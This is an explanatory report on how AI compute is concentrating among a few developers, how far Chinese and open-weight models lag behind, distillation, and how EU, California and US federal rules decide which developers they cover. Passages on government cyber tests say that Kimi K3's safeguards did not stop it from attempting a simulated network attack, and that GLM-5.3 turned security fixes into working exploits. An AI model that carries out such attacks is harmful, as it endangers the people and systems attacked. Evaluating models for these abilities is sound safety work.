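OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. In May 2026 it worked through what would happen if they started at 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled. Their share would grow by a third each year:

share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

The share would double in about two and a half years and pass 80% in five. Epoch AI calls this a naïve illustration, and five years of growth at these rates would be extraordinary.

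The data since then fit the illustration fairly well. Epoch AI found that spending was rising fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If each company's capacity grew as fast as its spending, their combined capacity would grow about 3.4-fold a year. That is 31% faster than the world's 2.6-fold growth, close to the third that Epoch AI had assumed. Their capacity may be growing faster than their spending because chips are improving, although higher rental prices work against this.

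Such concentration would sharply reduce how many near-frontier developers there could be. OpenAI had about 11% of the world's working compute at the end of 2025. If every developer put the same fraction of its chips into its largest run, anyone with a tenth of OpenAI's capacity would be near the frontier, and the rest of the world's chips could supply about 80 such developers. If two companies held 40% each, a rival would need 4% of the world's compute, and the remaining 20% could supply only five rivals. There could then be at most seven near-frontier developers, including the two leaders, and only if no chips were left for other uses of AI.

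More than seven developers could train near the frontier if smaller ones put more of their chips into a single run. Those developers would then have less compute for experiments and for serving the users whose payments fund the next run.

The leading developers' compute cannot grow faster than the world's total forever. The five leaders together already had 38% to 51% of working compute, so if they all grew a third faster than the total, they would be using all of it in about two to three and a half years. Epoch AI estimates that continued fourfold growth would then require the world to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates economic growth.

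The largest training runs are growing fivefold a year and new chip capacity only 2.5-fold, so the runs need a rising share of new chips to keep that pace. If the share stops rising, the runs will grow only 2.5-fold a year. A developer that stopped training larger models would then take 2.5 years to fall a factor of ten behind the frontier, instead of 1.4 years. The concentration of chips in the largest runs could therefore push some developers out at first and later give the remaining ones more time.

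### Cheaper chips and new entrants

Cheaper chips mainly increase the number of developers above a fixed compute threshold. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $190 million in rented H100s today. If rental prices fell in line with the 49% annual improvement in performance per dollar, the same run would cost about $86 million in two years, and many more organisations could afford it. But prices can also rise, as hourly GPU prices did by about 30% in early 2026 because supply was tight.

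Cheaper chips do much less to help other developers train near the frontier, because the leaders buy them too. Lower chip prices let a new developer train near the frontier only if the leaders stop spending the savings on larger training runs.

New entrants need a large data centre as well as money, and several companies can build one. According to Epoch AI, sites used by Google, xAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta have each held the record for computing capacity since August 2024. Meta's Hyperion site should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. At 40% of peak speed, it could perform about 1.3 × 10^28 operations in 100 days, 14 times Astra's training compute. A company that is more than an order of magnitude below the frontier today could therefore set the record for training compute with one run.

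But all these companies already had the chips to train near the frontier. The record shows that their order can change quickly, but it gives little reason to expect many newcomers. Reflection AI, the start-up that rents from SpaceX, is a better test of whether outsiders can join the group, since it has no large parent company. Until it or another newcomer releases a near-frontier model, five developers is a more reasonable forecast for the next few years than ten.

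### Training pooled over the internet

New developers might also emerge by pooling many small data centres or home computers over the internet to train models. In December 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* found that the largest models trained this way had used about 1,000 times less compute than leading models such as Grok 4. Their training compute had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold at the frontier. If both rates continued, pooled training would catch up in about five and a half years.

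The main technical problem is slow connections. In the ordinary method, the computers share their adjustments to the model's parameters after every batch of data. Over typical home connections, training a model of DeepSeek-V3's size this way would take about 5,000 years. In newer methods, each computer works through up to 500 batches before sharing its adjustments, and compresses what it sends. These methods make the model slightly worse, and the effect grows with the number of participants. Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that a network of 10,000 participants would need six times as much compute as a single data centre to train an equally good model.

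Epoch AI thinks these methods could work at the scale of today's largest runs, but doubts that anyone will gather enough chips. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, which simulates proteins, could have performed 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. A model trained with that much compute would be 1.7 orders of magnitude behind Astra. The Bitcoin network is a more generous comparison. Its equipment is worth about $30 billion, which would buy an AI data centre big enough for a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. That is three times Astra's compute, but a pooled network would take years to grow that large. If frontier compute grew fivefold a year for three years in the meantime, the run would finish 1.6 orders of magnitude behind.

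The leading companies can also use these methods. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish training that one company spreads over several of its own sites from training that a community runs on pooled resources with no central coordinator. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. Using many sites helps a company get around the limits on electricity at each one, so methods that need less communication may help the largest developers most. Kryś and colleagues expect those companies to stay in the lead.

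If thousands of people contributed chips to a successful pooled run and nobody was in charge, it would be unclear whom to count as the developer. But start-ups such as Prime Intellect and Nous Research have organised the largest pooled runs so far, and each could count as one developer. Money is a more immediate obstacle for them. By mid-2025, the most prominent start-ups in the field had raised about $145 million between them, less than the $180 million it would cost to rent the chips for one run a tenth the size of Astra's.

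## Whether closeness in compute means closeness in ability

The number of near-frontier developers matters for governance only if developers with similar training compute build models of similar ability. Compute and ability are strongly linked across very large gaps in compute, but better technique can offset a tenfold gap. DeepSeek trained its best model of April 2026 with about a fiftieth of the compute of the largest run then known, and it was roughly eight months behind the best American models.

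### What explains the best scores

The most direct test of the link comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, estimated each one's compute with the six-times rule, and compared it with the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They then fitted one equation to all the models:

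log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log10(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The log-odds of a score y, corrected for lucky guesses, is ln(y / (1 − y)). The period effect captures methods that spread through the whole field. The developer effect, or "secret sauce", is whatever lets one company consistently get more out of the same compute. The remainder is specific to each model. If a leader scores 80%, the equation predicts a score of about 64% for a rival with equally good methods and a tenth of the compute.

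Each effect can also be expressed as a multiple of compute. The period effect for late 2024, relative to early 2023, is 0.69, which is equivalent to 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5, times as much compute. This means methods improved about 3.5-fold a year.

Mertens and colleagues found that compute was the biggest factor in the performance of the top models. It accounted for 77% of the performance of Llama 2 70B, the best early model, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the best late one. Technique mattered more for weaker models. The compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold among major developers, and almost 8,000-fold with small developers included.

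The estimated differences between companies were also large. Microsoft got as much from its compute as small developers got from 61 times more, while DeepSeek's advantage was 2.3-fold. For OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the standard errors are nearly as large as the effects, so it remains unclear whether the developers nearest the frontier get more from their compute than small developers do.

Compute efficiency also varied widely among models from a single developer. Those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. If that variation is normally distributed, a model has about a 13% chance of outscoring another from the same developer and period that had ten times its compute, and a 29% chance if the other model had about three times its compute. Some of the variation is probably error in the compute estimates. But a compute ranking of developers within one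 order of magnitude of each other is still weak evidence of whose model is better.

The result for the best models depends on compute figures that look far too high. Mertens and colleagues took their figure for GPT-4.5, 4 × 10^27 FLOP, from a website of estimates. It is about 60 times Epoch AI's figure. With Epoch AI's figure in the same equation, compute would account for about 60% of the rise in log-odds since Llama 2 70B, instead of more than 100%.

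They reran the analysis without that website's estimates, which left DeepSeek-V3 as the best model, and compute was still the main driver. However, their estimate of DeepSeek-V3's training compute is 19 times Epoch AI's, probably because they applied the six-times rule to all 671 billion parameters instead of only the 37 billion active ones. Correcting this would cut compute's share of the rise from about four-fifths to about a quarter. Both shares are rough because better data would also change the 0.79. The study is good evidence that compute matters, but not that it explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier.

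### Models that break the pattern

Epoch AI publishes compute estimates alongside scores on its capabilities index:

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133.1 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |
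| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot, China) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

The uncertainty ranges of the last four models overlap, so the index can't reliably rank them. xAI used 86 times as much compute for Grok 4 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5 without getting a clearly better model. If methods improve threefold a year, six months of progress would explain less than a factor of two of that difference. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that xAI "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result".

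GPT-5 is a less certain exception than it first seems. Epoch AI judged that GPT-5 very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5, but Epoch's current figure for GPT-5 is slightly above the 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP it once listed for GPT-4.5. Both can be right if GPT-4.5 used about three times the compute Epoch listed, as its reported cost suggests. In either case, OpenAI got a much better model without a much larger training run.

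It did so by relying on new reasoning techniques in post-training. OpenAI could have applied them to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI points out that experiments on large models are slow and expensive, and Anthropic was already ahead in coding. Once developers have made the improvements that take little compute, they need larger training runs again, as with GPT-6 Astra.

DeepSeek's models improved about as fast as the best models in the world with little more training compute. Between V3 and V3.2, DeepSeek's training compute rose by only 27%, but its score rose by 13 points in a year. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. DeepSeek learned to train reasoning models within months of OpenAI, and it already had a good base model to apply the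 method to.

### How abilities spread while the leaders stay ahead

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains how weaker developers can keep catching up without overtaking the leaders. Better algorithms and cheaper chips increase the performance that a given sum of money buys, which has two effects. Under the access effect, more developers can afford to reach any fixed level of ability. Under the performance effect, everyone gets a better model for the same money, including the developers who spend the most.

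If methods improve threefold a year, a fixed ability needs a tenth of the compute after log(10)/log(3), or 2.1, years. If rental prices also fell in line with the 49% annual improvement in chip performance per dollar, a run that costs $190 million today could be matched for about $8 million by then. Pilz and colleagues cite a similarly steep fall for an image classifier, which cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

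Suppose three developers can use 10^27, 10^26 and 10^25 FLOP on a run, and a new ability needs 3 × 10^27 FLOP with today's methods. If their compute never changes, the largest developer reaches the ability in one year, the second in 3.1 years and the smallest in 5.2. By the time the second gets there, the largest can build a model that would need 3 × 10^28 FLOP with today's methods. The largest developer therefore finds each new ability first, whether it is useful or dangerous, and has about two years before the next developer has it too.

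In reality the leaders' compute also grows. If compute grows by a factor g each year and methods improve by a factor a, a follower that keeps pace has this lag:

lag in ability = distance / (log10(g) + log10(a))

If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency grows threefold, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute is 1.4 years behind in compute but about ten months behind in ability. If its compute stays flat, the developer needs 2.1 years to reach the leader's present ability, and by then the leader has about 290 times as much compute as the developer.

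Pilz and colleagues point out that a performance ceiling would weaken the leaders' advantage. On the equation that Mertens and colleagues fitted, a leader with ten times the compute is ahead by about 16 percentage points when it scores 80%, but by only two when it scores 98%. In a contest such as financial trading, even a slight advantage can be worth a lot, so developers may keep competing after test scores approach a ceiling.

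The model also assumes that everyone shares the same methods. Leading developers now publish much less about their methods than they did in 2019, which slows the access effect. Releasing an AI model's parameters greatly speeds up the effect, because other people can then use the AI model without paying for training.

### How many months behind

Several organisations have measured the lag directly, as the time since the leading models were only as good as the follower's best model is today. They include Epoch AI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). UK AISI's measurements are in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the newest results.

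| Measured by | Models and skill | Date or period | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models, general ability | Average since 2023 | 7 (range 4–14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | April 2026 | About 8 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, general ability | January–May 2026 | 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | Mid-2026 | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | About 7 |
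| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 |

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. The best ones are mostly Chinese, including Zhipu's GLM models, so the two kinds of lag largely apply to the same companies.

The four-month figure is partly the result of a lenient statistical criterion. Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as having caught up unless the older leading model was significantly better. If the open-weight model must score higher, the lag becomes six months, which is closer to the other results.

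These lags are much shorter than compute alone would predict. DeepSeek used 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP for V4 Pro, 1.7 orders of magnitude less than Grok 4, which was still the largest known run. By the formula above, DeepSeek should have been 17 months behind instead of eight. This is partly because Grok 4 was weak for the compute it used. DeepSeek also seems to get more ability from the same compute, though people dispute how much of that is its own work.

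In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 briefly seemed to have closed the gap. It beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models in one set of coding tests, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, as Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports. Moonshot's own results were more modest. On the 35 benchmarks it published, Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 but Claude Fable 5 on only 12, by the count of scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

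The British and American institutes then tested Kimi K3's hacking ability (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). They gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. It never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached 28.5. A model can therefore match the leading models in one skill and be well behind them in another.

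A gap in scores is harder to interpret than a gap in months. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. That could reflect a trivial difference in compute or a tenfold one, depending on how close both models are to the top of the scale. The gap may also widen again. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could lag by up to nine months because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation.

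### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This takes very little compute. A million answers of 10,000 tokens each make 10 billion tokens, and training a model of DeepSeek-V3's size on them would take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. Distillation can therefore bring a developer much closer to the frontier in ability while hardly changing its distance in compute.

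On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use to build competing models.

Nobody has shown publicly how much of Chinese developers' catching up comes from using US models to train their own. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters quoted an unnamed US official who said Washington considers this practice the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

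Kimi K3's uneven results are some evidence for the American view. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic, and The Decoder argues that the hacking tests support the accusation. A distilled model is trained on another model's outputs, and the public versions of American models have safeguards that limit help with hacking, so a model distilled from them could be weaker at hacking than at coding. But Moonshot may have put less effort into the model's hacking ability than into its coding ability.

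OpenAI's own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, is evidence on the other side. OpenAI could train it on the outputs of any model it owned without evading anyone's restrictions. The model scored 140.8 on Epoch AI's index in August 2025. A Qwen3 model that Alibaba had released a few weeks earlier, with almost the same training compute, scored 145.8. The uncertainty ranges overlap, and OpenAI had little reason to make a free model as strong as it could. Still, the comparison suggests that access to a stronger model is not enough, and that Chinese developers have considerable skill of their own.

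tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what Chinese developers can do with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from the United States, through smuggled chips and espionage as well as distillation. They single out distillation because it plausibly matters a good deal and would be relatively easy to reduce. If they are right, the measured lag of four to eight months describes followers who can learn from the leaders' newest models, and would grow if they lost that access.

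### Compute spent on answers

Training compute doesn't include the compute a model uses each time someone runs it. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and 32,000 tokens of working take about 32 times as much compute as 1,000. Two models with equal training compute can therefore perform very differently if one writes out more working than the other. Mertens and colleagues left reasoning models out of their study because they had no data on how much compute these models use when they answer.

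So the number of chips a developer has matters more than its largest training run suggests. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while ordinary computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. A developer that is short of chips, as many Chinese ones are, might match a leader's model on a test but be unable to run nearly as many copies. Pilz and colleagues note that the largest developers could use their extra copies for defence, such as finding security flaws before attackers with weaker models do.

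### Models the public has not seen

CAISI compares only released models, so the lag it measures excludes any lead that American developers have in unreleased models. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026 but did not offer a model of the same class to everyone until June. UK AISI tested Mythos Preview before its deployment and found that it substantially exceeded the previous trend in hacking ability. A comparison of only generally available models in May would have understated the American lead by up to two months.

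The delay before release varies by company. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its parameters 11 days later. If American developers test their models for longer before releasing them, public comparisons will make their Chinese rivals look closer than they are.

### Which count suits which risk

Distance from the compute frontier is most useful for predicting who will first discover a dangerous new ability. Pilz and colleagues expect it to be one of the largest spenders, and conclude that governments can address the most severe risks, at least for a time, by overseeing that small group. DeepSeek's record shows that a developer nearly two orders of magnitude behind in compute can be only months behind in ability, which is a reason to test models as well as oversee the largest spenders.

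For a particular harm, the relevant number is how many people can use a model capable of causing it, however far that model is from the frontier. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. Only four publicly released models, all closed, had completed it before. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. Once people can download such a model, the number of possible attackers depends on how many people can run it, even though the number of near-frontier developers has not changed. Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3 could turn newly published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each.

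The number of developers near the compute frontier and the number with access to a given ability will move further apart. The first may stay at about five for years, but Epoch AI expects any ability that appears at the frontier to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. Governments can use that delay to prepare defences, but it helps less where attack is much easier than defence, which Pilz and colleagues fear may be true of biotechnology.

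Some dangerous models need far less compute than frontier models. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, roughly a nine-millionth of Astra's compute, and Pilz and colleagues warn that similar tools could help someone develop a biological weapon. A count based on large training runs would miss the developers of such tools. Bommasani and colleagues therefore advise governments to decide what a threshold is meant to achieve before choosing what it measures, and to be ready to replace that measure as well as change the threshold's value.

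## How laws decide which developers are covered

Rules for frontier AI define which developers they cover in four main ways: by a fixed amount of training compute, by distance from the largest training run, by company size, or by name. The European Union's compute threshold covers all 12 developers on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, while California's covers two.

| Rule | Developers on the list that it covers | Number |
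|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 FLOP (EU AI Act) | All of them | 12 |
| More than 10^26 FLOP (California, basic duties) | xAI, Anthropic | 2 |
| More than 10^26 FLOP and over $500 million in yearly revenue (California, full duties) | xAI and Anthropic at most | 0–2 |
| Within 1 OOM of the largest run (proposed) | xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google | 5 |
| Named in the White House Accord (September 2026) | xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google, Nvidia | 6 |

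The mid-2025 count of two developers above the 10^26 threshold leaves out OpenAI, which by the end of that year was probably using more AI chips than any other developer. The true number was between one and three, because the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is speculative and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was also above the threshold if it used as much compute as its reported cost suggests. OpenAI has since trained GPT-6 Astra above the threshold, and Google and Meta may have crossed it too.

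### Fixed compute thresholds

The EU AI Act gives companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe extra duties, such as testing the models and reporting serious incidents. It classes these as models "with systemic risk" and presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The duties began to apply in August 2025.

Developers can plan around a fixed threshold. Before training starts, a company can work out whether its model will exceed the threshold without knowing what its rivals are doing. A model above the threshold this year will still be above it next year.

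The drawback is that the number of models above the threshold keeps rising. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is about 165 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to either cope with many models or raise the threshold over time. It expected even a 10^26 threshold to become hard to operate within a few years.

Supporters of fixed thresholds can correctly reply that a model doesn't become safer because a rival trains a bigger one, but the amount of compute needed to build a dangerous model also changes. If training methods improve threefold a year, a threshold meant to catch a particular ability has to fall at the same rate, from 10^25 FLOP to about 10^24 after two years. A threshold meant to catch the same few leaders would have to rise to 2.5 × 10^26 over the same period if frontier compute grows fivefold a year, so no single threshold can serve both purposes for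 long.

DeepSeek's V4 Pro was only about eight months behind the best American models, yet its estimated training compute is 3% below the EU's threshold. The European Commission can still designate a model below the threshold if it judges that the model's abilities or impact are comparable to those of models above it. A provider whose model is above the threshold can avoid designation by convincing the Commission that the model doesn't pose systemic risk.

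The Commission can also change the threshold itself without the EU having to pass the whole law again. Kumar and Manning note that its AI Office, which oversees these rules, can raise or lower the number. The Commission makes the change through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

The number of developers covered depends heavily on the threshold. On the mid-2025 list, doubling it to 2 × 10^25 FLOP would reduce the number from twelve to eight, and the law would no longer cover Nvidia, Huawei, Aramco and Inflection. Raising the current threshold tenfold, to 10^26 FLOP, would leave two. Epoch AI's list had 33 models above the current threshold, more than the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues recommended covering.

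The number of companies that have duties under the Act is harder to determine than the number above 10^25 FLOP. Kumar and Manning point out that the EU would not regulate a model that a company offers only in another market, such as China. If the three Chinese developers on the list and Aramco kept their models out of Europe, eight developers would remain. The Act may also exempt models that were on the market before August 2025, at least at first. The number could also be higher, because a company that substantially modifies someone else's model may take on duties of its own, and none of the published forecasts count such companies.

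### Thresholds that move with the frontier

A frontier-relative threshold covers any model whose training compute is within a set factor of the largest training run's. No government has enacted one. Such a threshold could make it easier for a regulator to plan its staffing, because Kumar and Manning expect the number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest run to stay at about 15 a year.

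In December 2026, a threshold set at a tenth of the frontier model's compute would have almost the same effect as California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, because a tenth of Astra's estimated compute is 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The two thresholds would have differed in mid-2025, when a tenth of Grok-3's compute was 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and they will differ again soon. If the frontier grows fivefold in the next year, the relative threshold will rise to 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP, while California's will stay at 10^26 unless legislators change it.

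The most serious objection to a relative threshold is that it stops covering models that are as dangerous as they ever were. Astra's release, for example, would have immediately ended GPT-4.5's coverage, although GPT-4.5 had not changed. A law could avoid this by keeping every model covered once it has qualified. But with 15 new models a year, the regulator would be responsible for 60 after four years, and the rule would no longer keep the workload steady, which was its justification. A reasonable compromise might be to require full testing only for new models and keep incident reporting for old ones.

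A relative threshold also requires someone to know how much compute the largest run used. Claude Opus 4 is above the threshold if the estimate for Astra is right, but below it if Astra used three times as much compute, so Anthropic would need a competitor's confidential figure to work out whether its own model was covered. A regulator could solve most of this problem by collecting compute figures in confidence and publishing one threshold each January. Companies would then know the threshold for the year, though a run that continued into the next year could still end up on the other side of the new one.

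California's *Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) comes close to this idea without adopting it. Its threshold is fixed, but by 1 January 2027 and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update it. One aim of the review is to ensure that "frontier model" applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which is a relative standard.

The department must also consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can check this. A moving threshold would make both difficult unless the state announced the figure in advance. The department can only recommend changes to the definition, and the legislature decides whether to make them.

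### Rules based on the size of the company

SB 53 classifies developers by both compute and money. Anyone who has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started a training run intended to use that much, is a "frontier developer". The total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run, which matters for reasoning models. A developer that used 6 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and the same amount for reinforcement learning would exceed the threshold, with a total of 1.2 × 10^26.

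A frontier developer becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates stops a rich parent company from avoiding the rule by putting its AI work into a small subsidiary.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, used the same compute line in its July 2026 text but added a test of spending:

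| Category | Money test, in addition to 10^26 FLOP | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, frontier developer | None | Publish basic facts about each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| SB 53, large frontier developer | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Also publish and follow a safety framework; publish summaries of risk assessments |
| FRONTIER Act (July), large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year |
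| FRONTIER Act (July), very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending in 36 months | Also undergo assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

New York and Illinois have followed California in enacting laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's law is the RAISE Act and Illinois's is SB 315. A federal draft from June 2026 largely shares the three laws' definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Unlike the state laws, the draft applies a revenue test even to ordinary frontier developers, so a company with little revenue could avoid the federal duties altogether.

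*Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists which companies the policy should cover among the choices California still has to make.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose that laws cover companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research and development, instead of focusing on individual models. They argue that much of the risk comes from how a company operates as a whole, including how it secures its models and uses them internally before release.

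A rule based on spending would probably cover Microsoft and Amazon. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 falls below every compute threshold in use, even though the company has far more chips than a near-frontier run requires. A spending rule could apply to Microsoft before it trains a larger model, while there is still time to check its safety practices.

Critics of company-size tests usually object that they miss small developers with capable models, as Bommasani and colleagues warn in their report for California's governor. Revenue is an especially poor measure of what a start-up can build, because investors can fund training before the company has any customers. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $190 million in rented chips. The July FRONTIER Act counts a developer as "large" only if it passes both a spending test and a revenue test, so a well-funded start-up with no product would escape the audits.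 Reflection AI, for example, has agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month. At that rate it would spend $5.4 billion in three years, but it would not count as large if its revenue over the same period stayed below $50 million.

Defenders of company tests have a partial answer. A test based on spending alone would cover a company like Reflection within seven months at the July bill's $1 billion threshold. Defenders can also argue that the biggest spenders will probably discover new dangerous abilities first, as Pilz and colleagues expect. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future, and that the state may then need another law.

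Legislators might have little time to pass a law. DeepSeek's record suggests that a developer with far less compute than the leaders could match a new ability of their models in less than a year.

SB 53's two-tier structure reduces the harm from setting the threshold in the wrong place. A small company that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP is exempt only from the more expensive duties. It must still report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. A start-up that adapts someone else's large model probably has no duties at all, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, that much compute.

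### Naming the companies

A government can avoid thresholds by listing the developers it covers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump published on 29 September 2026. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI.

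The companies have since agreed to dates, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board-level review by the same date. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

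The Accord covers six named companies, so no one has to estimate training compute to know who is covered. Five are the developers that were within one order of magnitude of the frontier in mid-2025, and the sixth is Nvidia, whose largest listed model was well outside that range. But a list goes out of date as soon as a newcomer catches up, and a voluntary list includes only companies that agreed to be on it. Microsoft and Amazon both have enough chips for a near-frontier run, but neither has signed. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026), the White House is considering whether to make the framework binding. It would then need a rule for adding companies, which again raises the problem of deciding which developers to cover.

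The federal government already runs a separate programme for reviewing models, and it decides case by case which ones are covered. Under an executive order from June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency determines what counts as a "covered frontier model", and the tests behind the decision may be classified. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the administration doesn't plan to publish the framework or its thresholds. Deciding case by case lets officials respond to a model's actual abilities, so they can cover a small but dangerous model. But without published thresholds, a company outside the discussions can't predict whether its next model will qualify, and outsiders can't check whether the government treats rivals equally.

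### The bills in Congress

Three bills on frontier AI were before Congress or in draft in early December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them.
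- The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and all three focus on "frontier" or "advanced" models rather than AI in general. Schiff's announcement, as carried by Targeted News Service, describes oversight for the "most advanced" and "most dangerous" development. A model can be dangerous without being among the most advanced, so the two descriptions may not cover the same models.

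The bills also differ in when they would start to apply. A rule that takes effect at release doesn't cover a model that a company keeps for its own use, however powerful. The SAFE AI Act would cover internal use directly. SB 53 covers it more lightly, by requiring large developers to send the state a summary, every three months by default, of the risks from using their own models internally.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act turned the word "frontier" into a legal test based on compute and money thresholds, which would be hard to keep current. Its sponsors wanted to focus oversight on "the largest developers and most advanced models", according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. Officials could raise the thresholds but never lower them, and had to review them at least once every two years. If compute at the frontier grew fivefold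 a year, it could rise as much as 25-fold between reviews.

Under the July text, officials also had to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency. Such advances usually mean that smaller models become dangerous, which is a reason to lower a threshold. But an official who reached that conclusion under this text could only ask Congress for a new law. Under an even stricter 2025 bill, the Secretary of Energy could have proposed a new definition, but it would have taken effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

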